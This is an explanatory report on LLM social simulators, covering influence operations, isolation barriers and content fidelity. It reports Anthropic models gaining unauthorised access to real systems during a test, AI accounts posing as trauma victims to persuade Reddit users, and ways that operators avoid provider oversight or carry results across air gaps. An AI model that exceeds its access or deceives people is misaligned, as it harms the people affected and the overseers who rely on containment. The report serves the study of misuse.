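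Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Iranians would have struggled to write such convincing articles a few years earlier. The model helped them by supplying fluent English. OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake social media accounts. An operator who gets an article accepted reaches the outlet's audience and gains some of its credibility. The reporting on these two operations does not show ChatGPT being used to simulate readers, editors or voters.

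### What is known about effects

Nobody has shown how much the campaigns of 2026 changed what people believe. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. Measuring it would require data on who saw the material, what they believed before and after, and what similar people who never saw it believed. Takedown reports usually include none of this. Researchers did have suitable data for the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

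There is better evidence on the use of AI to produce content. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) report that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger in the cases they studied for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks. They call the results "AI slop" in their subtitle, though researchers had expected AI to make campaigns more sophisticated. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a website with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI. The site published more afterwards, and people in a survey experiment found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. A propagandist benefits from writing faster without becoming less persuasive, but doesn't need a simulator to do so.

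DiResta also describes Iranian state propagandists asking Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, which comes closer to planning. A model can write such a plan from what it has learned about propaganda and politics, so the plan isn't evidence that anyone tested it on a simulated public. Evidence that a campaign was "AI-planned" may show only that someone spent a few minutes asking a chatbot for a strategy, which is far less work than running a credible rehearsal.

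### Synthetic voters in lawful campaigns

Simulated audiences are entering politics through parties, which have less reason than covert operators to hide their research. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about *Fake Plastic Voters*, his team's paper on when a party may use a simulated focus group.

Under the team's first rule, a party that wants to understand how voters make sense of politics shouldn't use a simulated group, because much of what a focus group reveals comes through silences, embarrassment and body language. A party that wants to choose between messages or positions may use one, depending on two other considerations. The first is how serious and reversible the decision is. Internal brainstorming carries almost no risk, but Novelli thinks no party should decide on an alliance this way.

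The other is how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. The crudest method is to ask a chatbot to invent a voter. Models tend to produce average people this way, leaving out the unusual people who often sway others. A digital twin of a real person is the opposite extreme. It may be more accurate, but it raises the most legal difficulties and needs the most computing power. Novelli prefers a middle option, a simulated population whose traits are distributed like those of real voters but that doesn't copy any individual.

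Covert operators could easily satisfy these rules. A failed post from a fake account loses the operator little and can be reversed, so choosing its wording falls in the low-risk category. The legal problems with digital twins would also deter a political party more than a propagandist with access to millions of household records. The shortage of unusual people is a problem for both, especially in a rehearsal, where a few stubborn or influential people can change the course of the whole discussion.

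Guidelines like these show that researchers take the practice seriously, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. Karpas introduces synthetic focus groups as "coming soon to a campaign near you". Vendors' offers are not enough to establish whether these focus groups help. That would require knowing which campaigns bought them, what the campaigns changed as a result, and whether real voters responded better.

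Politicians help decide what the public talks about. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor who has studied campaign technology since 1996, fears that if they ask an AI what people think and repeat the answer in speeches, the artificial opinion may become part of the reality that voters respond to. This could happen without any deception. She also points out that human focus groups were always an imperfect simulation of the public, so AI simulations shouldn't be compared with perfect knowledge.

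### Simulations of foreign publics

A simulation of another country's citizens can look like preparation for an influence operation even when its purpose is academic. In one case from Taiwan, Chihhao Yu, co-director of the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center, told Domino Theory about an April 2025 paper on creating millions of virtual people from the activity of 10 million users of X and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. Taiwanese media had worried that China could use such technology to simulate Taiwan's society and predict its reactions.

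Domino Theory attributes the paper to Xiamen University but doesn't give its title. The description closely resembles SocioVerse, the simulator with a pool of 10 million real users. If that is the paper Yu meant, the attribution is probably a mistake, since SocioVerse appears to come mainly from Fudan University in Shanghai. The mistake would matter because the suspicion rests partly on Xiamen University being home to the Taiwan Research Institute, which according to Domino Theory runs computer simulations in support of "complete national unification".

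No operational use of the 10-million-user model against Taiwan is publicly known. It is also doubtful that the model could be used as it stands, because people who post on X or Xiaohongshu are not a representative sample of Taiwanese society, and adding more of them wouldn't fix that. However, someone with good data on Taiwan could adapt the method, and GoLaxy's files show that at least one Chinese company has collected such data. Yu says only that he doesn't rule out that China understands Taiwan's demographics better than Taiwan would like.

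### What observers cannot see

Platforms see an operation's accounts and posts, and AI companies see what customers type into their models, which is how OpenAI came to read the Russian operators' reports. Neither can see a simulation that an operator runs on its own computers with an open-weight model, because it produces no posts and sends nothing to an AI company. The messages it selects look no different from ones an experienced editor picked.

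Some operators already run models locally for other tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff that ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally to write content and to monitor and profile targets. OpenAI learned of this only because someone connected with the operation also used ChatGPT to edit status reports.

The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose half of all influence operations tested messages on simulated people, and investigators of such an operation had a 10 per cent chance of discovering this. The chance of finding a simulator in any one case would then be 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Investigators would find none in six independent cases with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If their chance of discovering a simulator were 80 per cent instead, that probability would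 fall to 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent.

The true chance is probably nearer the low end for platform takedowns and higher for leaks of internal files. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since investigators catch careless operators more easily. Linvill noted that the Russians' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped expose them, and an operator disciplined enough to rehearse campaigns in private would be less likely to make that mistake. The first clear case of a covert campaign planned in a simulator is more likely to come from leaked files or a former employee than from activity visible on a platform.

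## What offline and isolated environments can and cannot prevent

Developers of social simulators often respond to concerns about misuse by saying that they run their software in isolation, which can keep simulated posts away from real people. Isolation does much less to stop someone from planning a campaign with a simulator, because planning doesn't require a connection to the target platform.

### What "offline" means for GASim

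In the ethics statement for GASim, the fast hybrid simulator from May 2026, Zhou and colleagues say they ran all their simulations in "isolated and offline sandboxed environments with no connectivity to real-world platforms" to reduce the risk of misuse.

Zhou and colleagues' setup nevertheless included an internet connection. A run has 10,000 agents and 30 steps. At each step, 100 agents write posts using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that the researchers ran locally. The other 9,900 have numerical opinions, so the software must convert each post into a number from −1 to 1. The researchers did this with GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's computers. The software sends OpenAI each post and a description of the topic, and GPT-4o mini returns a score.

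If all 100 agents write a post at every step, one run sends 3,000 posts to OpenAI. "Offline" therefore means that the agents can't reach X or Weibo, the two platforms from which the researchers had collected their data. It doesn't mean that the computer is completely separated from outside networks, or "air-gapped".

The statement is still accurate if "platforms" means social media platforms, and GPT-4o mini can't publish a post on X by scoring it. But a reader who saw only "isolated and offline" would not expect the server to contact another company thousands of times. Zhou and colleagues could remove this connection by scoring posts with a local model too, though they would have to check that its scores were as good.

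### How other developers separate their simulations

A replica of the technology section of Voat, a defunct forum that resembled Reddit, is the most strictly isolated of the recent simulators. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) describes a "closed environment" in which every language model runs locally. The software takes in no live news, and agents can share web links only from a stored list of 1,000. The team also avoided using outside services to score posts for toxicity.

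Tomašević and colleagues worked locally for different reasons than Zhou and colleagues. Local models with fixed settings make a run easier to reproduce. The team also needed toxic content to imitate Voat, and working locally let them use an uncensored model, whereas commercial models tend to suppress such content. A strictly isolated simulation can therefore produce more harmful content than a less isolated one that uses a commercial model, because the provider might refuse some of the requests.

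BotVerse, the simulator that pits disinformation agents against sceptical ones, is isolated in only one direction, because its agents read live posts from Bluesky. In Allegrini and colleagues' demonstration, the malicious agents write false stories to match what is currently popular there. If someone copied one of those stories out of the simulator, it would be more useful to a propagandist than a story about an invented town. Live input also gives outsiders some influence over the simulation, because anything they post on Bluesky could end up in an agent's prompt.

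SandboxSocial is closer to a real platform, because its agents control accounts on a working Mastodon server. Touzel and colleagues ran that server in the cloud, and the software updated it together with a virtual version of the platform. In their ethics statement, they justify the simulator mainly by arguing that defenders need it, and they don't present isolation as the answer to misuse.

*IO Factory* describes a "controlled simulated platform", where "controlled" means that the researchers decide what differs between a run with a campaign and a run without one. People can download the language model, Gemma 4, and run it themselves, but the word "controlled" doesn't establish whether the machines running it could reach the internet.

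The term "sandbox" can be just as vague. Zhang and colleagues, who built the short-video simulator, use "LLM sandbox" for a family of artificial environments that includes Smallville and OASIS. They call their experiments safe because testing a new promotion rule in a simulation doesn't change what any real user sees. That is a real benefit, but a simulator can provide it while permanently connected to the internet.

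### Five barriers and what they stop

A developer can put at least five barriers between a simulation and the outside world.

- **No platform logins.** The software has no accounts, passwords or access keys for live platforms, so agents can't post there in the normal way.
- **Blocked outgoing traffic.** A firewall refuses connections from the simulation's computer, except perhaps to a short list of approved addresses. GASim could run behind a firewall that allowed traffic only to OpenAI.
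- **Local models.** Every language model runs on the developer's own machines, so no outside AI company receives the prompts or the posts. The computer may still be connected to the internet.
- **An air gap.** The computer has no network connection at all, and people carry files in and out by hand. This also requires local models.
- **Checks on exported files.** Someone examines the posts, logs, charts and trained models before they leave the research environment.

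The table shows how far each barrier would prevent seven kinds of harm if it worked as intended. "Partly" means the barrier blocks some routes to the harm but not others.

| Harm | No platform logins | Blocked outgoing traffic | Local models | Air gap | Checks on exported files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software posts on a live platform by accident | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Real people unknowingly talk to agents during a run | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
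| Personal data reaches outsiders | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Someone copies persuasive text and uses it elsewhere | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Someone applies a strategy learned from a run | No | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Someone else reuses the released code | No | No | No | No | Only by stopping the release |
| The person running the simulation removes the barrier | No | No | No | No | No |

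Removing platform logins is a strong protection in most simulators because the agents can only choose from a list of simulated actions. In *IO Factory*, the language model proposes an action from the list, and the software checks that the agent has permission to take it before updating the simulated platform. If the model wrote that it wanted to post on X, nothing would happen, because the list contains no such action. An agent with a web browser would be harder to contain, because it might fill in a public form that doesn't require a login or open its own account.

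Personal data can escape in several ways, so protecting it takes several safeguards. If a simulator builds personas from real people's posts and sends those personas to a commercial model, the provider receives the data even when a firewall blocks every other connection. Using a local model would prevent that, but no network barrier stops a researcher from publishing a revealing example in a paper. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* addressed this risk by removing or anonymising the names of Reddit users and by paraphrasing examples or masking identifying details.

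The last row of the table depends on who controls the computer. A university's IT department can run a firewall that its researchers can't switch off, and can notice if someone tries, but a propagandist who owns the computer can change the settings.

### What isolation would have changed on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit shows how much isolation can prevent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The people didn't know they were part of a study. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of 1,532 comments from the experiment. The archive may be incomplete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783.

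For each discussion, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and another language model compared them in a tournament. The accounts posted the winner after a random delay. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also used language models to infer the other person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from that person's earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them personally. In another, they used a model trained on comments that had changed someone's mind in the forum.

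Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 per cent of the archived comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity, such as a job or an experience of trauma. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. The manual check could catch abusive comments but could not remove harm caused by the deception itself.

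The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it in late April. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first, it said suppressing publication would be disproportionate because the findings were important and the risks minimal. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action.

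Isolation would have prevented the worst of this. If the researchers had worked with a saved copy of the forum and stopped after the tournament, nobody would have confided in an invented trauma counsellor. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people, but an isolated study wouldn't have put AI accounts in their discussions.

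The moderators cited OpenAI as a better example. It had also used r/ChangeMyView to test how persuasive its models were, but it worked from a downloaded copy and did not experiment on the forum's members without their consent. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) opens with the backlash to a Reddit experiment of this kind and asks whether researchers can model social media users without compromising their privacy. It presents a simulation of private and public discussions as a way to study online behaviour.

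An isolated study would have missed some evidence. On the real forum, people awarded a mark called a delta when a comment changed their view, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account. A simulated user can only provide a language model's prediction of whether a person would have awarded one.

Isolation would also not have stopped the study from producing persuasive text. At 16 candidates per reply, the archived comments alone correspond to about 24,500 candidates. An isolated version of the study could have generated and ranked all of them, and built the same profiles from a saved copy of people's posts. The forum's members would not have been exposed to the text, but anyone with access to the results could have used the highest-ranked arguments elsewhere.

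### When a barrier fails

People can wrongly believe that a test environment is isolated. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. Some of Anthropic's most powerful models then gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Those models could operate computers and were being tested on their hacking ability. A simulated football fan who can only like, post and follow is far less likely to do anything similar. The risk would increase if developers gave their agents a browser or let them run code to make them more realistic.

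The incident also shows why describing an environment as offline isn't enough. Before a run, a developer can take a few minutes to try contacting an outside address from the same computer and account that the agents will use. If the attempt succeeds, the environment isn't offline, even if the researchers meant it to be, and someone needs to close or justify the connection.

### When a simulated platform shares an interface with a live one

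The more closely a simulator copies a platform's software, the less work it takes to connect its agents to the real platform. SandboxSocial, whose public code is called mastodon-sim, uses a research server that runs actual Mastodon software, so the server accepts the same kinds of commands as a public Mastodon server. The main technical differences between the two are the server address and the account details.

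Mastodon servers also exchange posts with each other by default. A researcher who wants a private server has to turn this off or restrict which servers it can contact. Otherwise, a post could spread beyond the researcher's server even if the agents only had accounts there. Touzel and colleagues add that others can adapt their approach to any open-source platform, so the same issue could arise on other platforms.

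OASIS and similar simulators offer more protection against this kind of accident because their agents' commands only change a database. They have no server address to swap, so to connect the agents to X, a programmer would have to write new code that translates commands such as "repost" into the ones X uses, though this would be a small job.

A shared interface therefore makes accidents more likely but does little to help an experienced operator. The operator's harder task, as IntelEye found, is getting accounts that a live platform doesn't block, and a simulator's code doesn't make that easier.

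### Isolation does not travel with the code

A statement that "all simulations are conducted" in isolation describes only the researchers' own runs. The code for GASim, BotVerse, SandboxSocial and the Voat replica is public, so anyone who downloads it can run it outside the original researchers' firewall.

Developers could prevent the software from running when it detects an internet connection. That would avoid some careless mistakes, but anyone who can edit the code could delete the check. Leaving out a platform login has the same limitation, because the next user can add one.

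Some simulators are also easy to use. Lin and colleagues designed SimSpark for researchers who can't program, with a visual interface for creating characters and changing their environment. It would be just as convenient for a campaign consultant. Schwager and colleagues found that the models they tested performed similarly after fine-tuning. They conclude that people with limited resources could imitate users effectively without the most advanced models or elaborate prompts. Their concern is about the method, so running their original experiment on an isolated computer would not have reduced it.

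Authors sometimes ask people who use their work to be careful. Tomašević and colleagues warn that their released files contain offensive content and ask people to "handle, quote, and redistribute responsibly". In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one language-model agent receives a false account of how some objects moved, and the experiment tests whether that agent misleads the others. The paper acknowledges that its deceptive prompts and mechanisms may be dual-use and asks readers to use them only for research, defence and the development of safer systems.

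A request like this may influence a researcher who wants to act responsibly, but it won't stop someone who doesn't. The prompts in *When Truth Is Distributed* probably pose little risk, since an operator could easily tell a language model to insist on a falsehood without reading the paper. A tested method for making the falsehood spread would be more useful to an operator, and readers can learn that from a paper even if its code is never released.

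### A result can leave in a notebook

Network barriers control what a computer sends, but a person using it can still learn the simulation's most useful result, which may be very small.

Suppose an operator writes and numbers 100 versions of a slogan at home, then tests them on a simulator with a perfect air gap. The operator only needs to remember the number of the winning version and doesn't have to copy any text. That number fits in seven bits, which can represent 128 different values. A finding about timing, such as the *IntervenSim* result on restricting a topic early, is just as easy to remember.

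A model trained to persuade simulated voters is much easier to guard with export checks than a single lesson from its training. A full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Taking it across an air gap would require a storage device, and a person checking exported files would have a good chance of noticing it.

In its planning phase, *IO Factory* produces drafts that come with templates for posts and rough indicators of how plausible or effective each might be. It also records the run, so researchers can trace an overall result back to the posts that produced it. An operator could use the same records to find the posts with the largest simulated effects.

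A research group could keep those records private and publish only averages, but the average may be all an operator needs, and omitting it would make the research much less useful. Luo and colleagues argue that the policy value of simulations cannot be separated from their potential for misuse. A health department that learns which message reassures people about a vaccine also learns something about which messages work less well, and a firewall cannot release the first finding while holding back the second.

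The information an operator takes out of an air-gapped simulator may still be wrong. If the simulator ranks slogans badly, its ranking is useless. The air gap makes no difference, because the operator can take out an accurate forecast as easily as an inaccurate one.

### Isolation can help a covert operator

An operator who wants to rehearse a campaign in secret has good reason to isolate the simulation, because isolated agents can't accidentally reveal the plan. An air-gapped simulator running an uncensored model would protect that plan just as well as it would protect a researcher's data.

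GASim's connection to OpenAI weakens its isolation but gives an outside company a limited chance to notice misuse. OpenAI would see a long series of posts, each with a request to score its attitude, and ordinary market research looks the same. An operator who wanted to avoid even this scrutiny could replace GPT-4o mini with a local model.

Local models protect the privacy of people whose posts a researcher has collected, and they let others repeat an experiment after a commercial model has disappeared. But with a local model, no provider can refuse a request or investigate the user. For a university that handles sensitive data, privacy will often matter more than this loss of oversight. A covert operator gets the same privacy, however, so using local models isn't evidence that a project is safe from misuse.

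### The case for combining safeguards

Organisations protect computer systems with several safeguards because any one of them may fail, and isolation can reasonably be treated as one of these safeguards. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) takes this approach to simulated users that imitate difficult customers. The researchers limited their tests to harmless tasks with fixed goals. For other settings, they recommend screening the tasks, adding safety filters and building limits on toxicity and unfairness into the process that creates the personas.

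*Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* also combines precautions. Its researchers avoided generating harassment, private information or harmful misinformation, and released no components optimised for persuasion beyond the tool needed for the audit. Unlike isolation, these choices affect what a later user receives.

Several barriers can make accidents very unlikely. Suppose the chance that someone leaves a working login in the software and the chance that the firewall is open are each 1 per cent. If these mistakes are independent and an accidental post requires both, the chance that a run is exposed is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The calculation no longer holds if both mistakes have the same cause. For example, a team that wrongly believes it is connected to a test server might deliberately provide a login and open the firewall.

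Adding network barriers does not prevent harms that don't depend on the simulation's network access. A simulation with no logins, a strict firewall and an air gap is very unlikely to post on X, but its user can still write down the best slogan and use it elsewhere. Publishing the code lets other people do the same.

In GASim's statement, Zhou and colleagues name misuse as the risk and respond by isolating their own simulations. This prevents their agents from spreading harmful content during the research, but it doesn't limit someone who downloads GASim to use in a campaign. That gap is the statement's main weakness, though it would be unfair to criticise them for it, since they don't claim that isolation is sufficient.

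## Realistic simulation versus control of harmful content

Isolation keeps a simulation's posts away from the public, but researchers still have to decide what those posts may contain. Real platforms carry insults, slurs and false claims. Someone testing whether a moderation rule protects newcomers, or why a rumour survives a correction, needs simulated users who post such content, but developers train most language models not to produce it.

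Content control means any limit on the harmful material that a simulation takes in, produces or releases. It can change the result of an experiment because harmful posts seldom come equally from all sides. For example, a thread might have six calm posts supporting a proposal and four abusive posts opposing it. If support counts as +1 and opposition as −1, the average opinion is 0.2. A filter that deletes the abusive posts raises the average to 1, so agents that read the filtered thread respond to unanimous support that the original thread did not have.

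### Four kinds of fidelity

Whether a cleaned simulation is still realistic depends on what the researcher compares with the real platform. Many studies check whether the simulated opinion curve, which plots users' average attitude score over time, follows the real one. This average can hide polarization, since it is zero both when everyone is neutral and when half the users are at 0.8 and the other half at −0.8.

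Linguistic fidelity is how closely simulated posts match real ones in features such as length, wording, topics and emotional tone. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, asked a small Llama model to imitate X users and checked whether its posts scored as hateful where the real ones did. After further training on real English replies, the correlation between the two sets of hate scores rose from 0.23 to 0.50. The same kind of training lowered the correlation from 0.33 to 0.20 for English posts by politicians, and from 0.16 to 0.04 for German replies. The scores varied a lot between repetitions, and the researchers consider their classifiers unreliable for German. Even so, a model's success at imitating hostility in one setting is weak evidence that it can do so in another.

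Toxicity is a narrower measure. A classifier estimates how likely each post is to be toxic, and researchers compare the average score or the share of posts above a threshold. The position of toxic posts also matters, because an abusive opening post and an abusive reply deep in a thread reach different people.

Network structure covers who interacts with whom: how many contacts people have, whether a few users dominate, and whether the same pairs keep talking. Li and Ji's climate experiments suggest that a simulation could do well on all four kinds of fidelity and still mispredict how a message affects people.

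### GASim's opinion curves

GASim shows how far a simulator can get on the first kind of fidelity with very little text. The 100 agents that use a language model at each step are those whose contacts disagree most, which the software measures by entropy:

e = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of an agent's contacts who hold a particular opinion, and the sum runs over all the opinions present. The value of e is 0 if the contacts all agree, 1 if they split evenly between two opinions, and 2 if they split evenly among four. Because the software chooses again at each of the 30 steps, up to 3,000 of the 10,000 agents could write something during a run.

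Strong opinions heavily influence what the chosen agents write. When one of these agents retrieves earlier posts from memory, the software links similar posts and weights each link by the product of the posts' two opinion scores and their similarity. With a similarity of 0.7, two posts with opinions of 0.9 and 0.8 get a weight of about 0.50, while two with opinions of 0.2 and 0.1 get 0.014.

A neural network updates the opinions of all the other agents in one calculation, using each agent's past opinions, its contacts' opinions and a profile. As in the older opinion models, these agents receive posts only as scores, so abusive wording affects them only if it changes the score.

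Zhou and colleagues compared GASim's average opinion with real discussions of three controversies, using four measures:

- The average error is the typical vertical gap between the two curves, on an opinion scale from −1 to 1.
- The variance of the error is low if the gap stays about the same size throughout.
- The correlation is high if the curves rise and fall together, even if one sits well above the other.
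- The Fréchet distance compares their overall shapes. Imagine a person walking along one curve and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards. The distance is the shortest leash that would let both finish.

The table compares GASim with HiSim, the earlier hybrid simulator, and with relative agreement, a bounded-confidence model that uses no text. Lower values are better for every measure except correlation.

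| Topic | Simulator | Average error | Variance of error | Correlation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Russian interference in the 2016 election | GASim | 0.070 | 0.0074 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| | HiSim | 0.107 | 0.0167 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| | Relative agreement | 0.163 | 0.0886 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Boycotts over Xinjiang cotton | GASim | 0.081 | 0.0060 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| | HiSim | 0.230 | 0.0103 | −0.35 | 0.34 |
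| | Relative agreement | 0.105 | 0.0073 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Alleged cheating in a Chinese maths contest | GASim | 0.072 | 0.0058 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| | HiSim | 0.248 | 0.0167 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Relative agreement | 0.482 | 0.0130 | 0.20 | 0.62 |

GASim did best on every measure. Zhou and colleagues describe its average error as below 1 per cent, but errors of 0.07 to 0.08 on a scale two points wide are about 4 per cent of its range.

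On the Xinjiang cotton topic, the model without text came fairly close to GASim on three of the four measures and beat HiSim on all four. Within GASim, the numerical part also seems to matter most. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the neural network with an older opinion formula, the error on the election topic rose from 0.070 to 0.103 and the correlation fell from 0.43 to −0.10. Replacing the memory system of the agents that write raised the error only to 0.077 and lowered the correlation to 0.29.

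A simulator can match an opinion curve without generating realistic abuse, because the curve shows the average across all agents, weighted equally, and the 100 that write are only 1 per cent of them. If safety training made each of those 100 half a point too mild, the average would shift directly by only 0.005, although their scores would also influence their contacts.

The match is also weaker evidence than it appears. Zhou and colleagues trained the neural network on the first ten steps of the real data, then judged the simulator on all 30. They argue that this avoids leakage because the test used new agents, but the training partly rewarded matching the average opinion, which is what the test measures. They also gave the agents real news at set points. GPT-4o mini scored both the real and simulated posts, so if it misclassified sarcasm as support in both, the curves could match and both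 be wrong.

### Why GASim's developers kept controversial posts

Zhou and colleagues replaced users' public identifiers with numbers but kept controversial content, "strictly to maintain the statistical fidelity of opinion dynamics". That is a good reason to include such posts when calculating the real curve, because leaving them out would distort it, just as deleting the four abusive posts distorted the thread.

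The case for keeping a post's text is weaker once GPT-4o mini has scored it, because plotting the curve requires only the score and the date. The text is still useful for checking the scores or rescoring posts with a better model, but identifying users by number gives them limited privacy if a search for their exact words leads to their accounts.

This policy concerns posts the researchers collected and doesn't require the simulator to write anything harmful. GASim's agents use a standard Llama model with its safety training intact. They are prompted to keep their biases unless the evidence is convincing. In the maths contest, for example, an agent might doubt a student's success because she attends a vocational school. None of the four measures checks whether the posts resemble real ones, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the text "lacks authenticity".

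### Agents that are too agreeable

Studies that need realistic arguments can't avoid the effects of safety training so easily. Taillandier and colleagues describe two ways language models make simulated people too similar. Training text over-represents some groups, so an agent whose persona has little detail drifts towards an average person. Developers then train the model to give helpful and inoffensive answers, which narrows its behaviour further. In tests of several open models cited in the review, this second stage moved different models towards similar, socially acceptable behaviour.

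Such training also encourages a model to agree with whoever it is talking to, so partisans in a simulated dispute may politely give way when real ones would hold their position. According to research cited in the review, these habits affect what agents do as well as how they talk.

Taillandier and colleagues propose a way to track the loss of variety:

H = 1 − (variance of opinions now) / (variance of opinions at the start)

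If the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.05 during a run, H is 0.8, meaning four-fifths of the initial variance has disappeared. Real people sometimes converge too, so a high H indicates a fault only if a comparable human group stayed more divided. The review proposes this diagnostic for others to try but reports no measurements with it.

Refusals also distort a simulation by affecting mostly hostile characters. If 80 mild users and 20 hostile ones each try to write one post, and the model refuses half of the hostile posts, only 10 of the remaining 90 posts are hostile. The hostile share drops from 20 to 11 per cent, and a researcher who discards failed responses might not notice the change.

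Few experiments isolate the effect of safety training on how opinions move. In one, by the OASIS team, simulated agents discussed a novelist's career, and the group shifted further towards caution when an uncensored model ran them. The experiment used only one scenario and had no human discussion of the same case for comparison. It shows that safety training can change a simulated outcome, but not which version was closer to human behaviour.

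### Agents that become caricatures

An obvious remedy for blandness is to give each agent more information about the person it imitates. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, tested this by having six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election. The models replied to the same posts the users had answered. One prompt contained only a score for the user's political leaning, while the other contained the username, biography and 30 past tweets. A classifier then labelled each reply as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral.

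When DeepSeek was given only users' political leaning, its replies on behalf of Republican users were pro-Republican about 45 per cent of the time. With the posting history, this rose to 95 per cent. However, the history also made DeepSeek take sides more often for users whom the researchers had classed as neutral, and the share of neutral replies for them fell from 71 to 13 per cent.

An agent's replies can match a user's party 95 per cent of the time without matching the user's behaviour. Nudo and colleagues scored each pro-Republican tweet as 1, each neutral one as 0 and each pro-Democrat one as −1, and classed a user as Republican if the average exceeded 0.25. Someone with 20 pro-Republican tweets and 30 neutral ones averages 0.4, so they count as Republican although they take no side in 60 per cent of their tweets. An agent that took the Republican side in 95 per cent of its replies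 would be far more partisan than that user.

Toxicity also rose when the models had the history. Nudo and colleagues called a reply toxic if an automated classifier scored it above 0.6 out of 1. About 5 per cent of the real users' replies were toxic by this measure. All six models produced few toxic replies when they had only the political leaning, but Google's models exceeded the human rate when they had the history.

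The researchers also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. Most models tended to write replies more toxic than the typical tweet, and a large cluster of replies from Google's models was at least as toxic as the worst of the 30. These models still had their safety training, but the researchers suggest that the real tweets in the prompt weakened its effect.

The agents also exaggerated style. Only 12.5 per cent of the real tweets contained an emoji and 3.7 per cent a hashtag, while more than 49 per cent of Mistral's replies used them. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji almost 20 times as often as people did, and the models repeated hashtags such as #MAGA2024 up to 10 to 15 times as often. The distortion affected supporters of both parties but was stronger for those on the right.

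The experiment's design may explain some of this. The past tweets were all about politics, so the models had no examples of these people talking about anything else. The prompts also set a limit of 100 characters, which may favour slogans, but that limit applied in both conditions, so it can't explain why the history made things worse.

A single model could also be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. Given the history, the larger Gemini model came closest to the users' real mix of partisan and neutral replies, but Google's models were the ones that wrote more toxic replies than humans did. A researcher who chose a model only for its political realism would have picked one that was too toxic.

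### An uncensored model on a copy of Voat

By contrast, Tomašević and colleagues ran their replica of Voat's technology forum on an uncensored version of a Mistral model. Their agents had right-of-centre politics, and each had a toxicity setting, which was "absolutely no" for 80 per cent of them, "no" for 15 per cent and "moderately" for 5 per cent. The team ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

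The simulation averaged 610 users and 593 threads per run, close to Voat's 591 and 569, and covered similar topics. But its average toxicity was 0.143, about 20 per cent higher than Voat's 0.119.

The average combines two opposite errors. Simulated opening posts were too toxic, scoring 0.116, almost four times the 0.031 on Voat. Simulated comments were too mild, scoring 0.161 compared with 0.189. Voat users usually opened threads calmly and became nasty in the replies, whereas the agents were fairly hostile from the start.

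Making every post slightly less toxic would not fix this. Reducing all the scores by 17 per cent would make the overall average match Voat's, but the opening posts would still be about three times as toxic as Voat's, and the comments, at 0.134, would be further from the real forum's level than before.

The model was only one cause of the toxicity. In separate ten-day runs with the same uncensored model but neutral personas, average toxicity fell by 47 per cent. Tomašević and colleagues suspect that the personas, the prompts for opening posts and the supplied web links encouraged the agents to start discussions confrontationally. They did not run the same forum with a safety-trained model, so the study can't show how much realism the uncensored model added. They suggest that comparison as a next step.

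The simulated network differed from Voat's in ways that could matter for research on harassment. The most connected 1 per cent of users typically had 20 per cent of all connections on Voat, compared with 7 per cent in the simulation. Repeated exchanges made up 8.7 per cent of links between users on Voat and 5.9 per cent in the simulation. The agents had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items in a thread, so an agent could insult another user one day and respond the next as if nothing had happened. Removing safety training does not fix this lack of memory.

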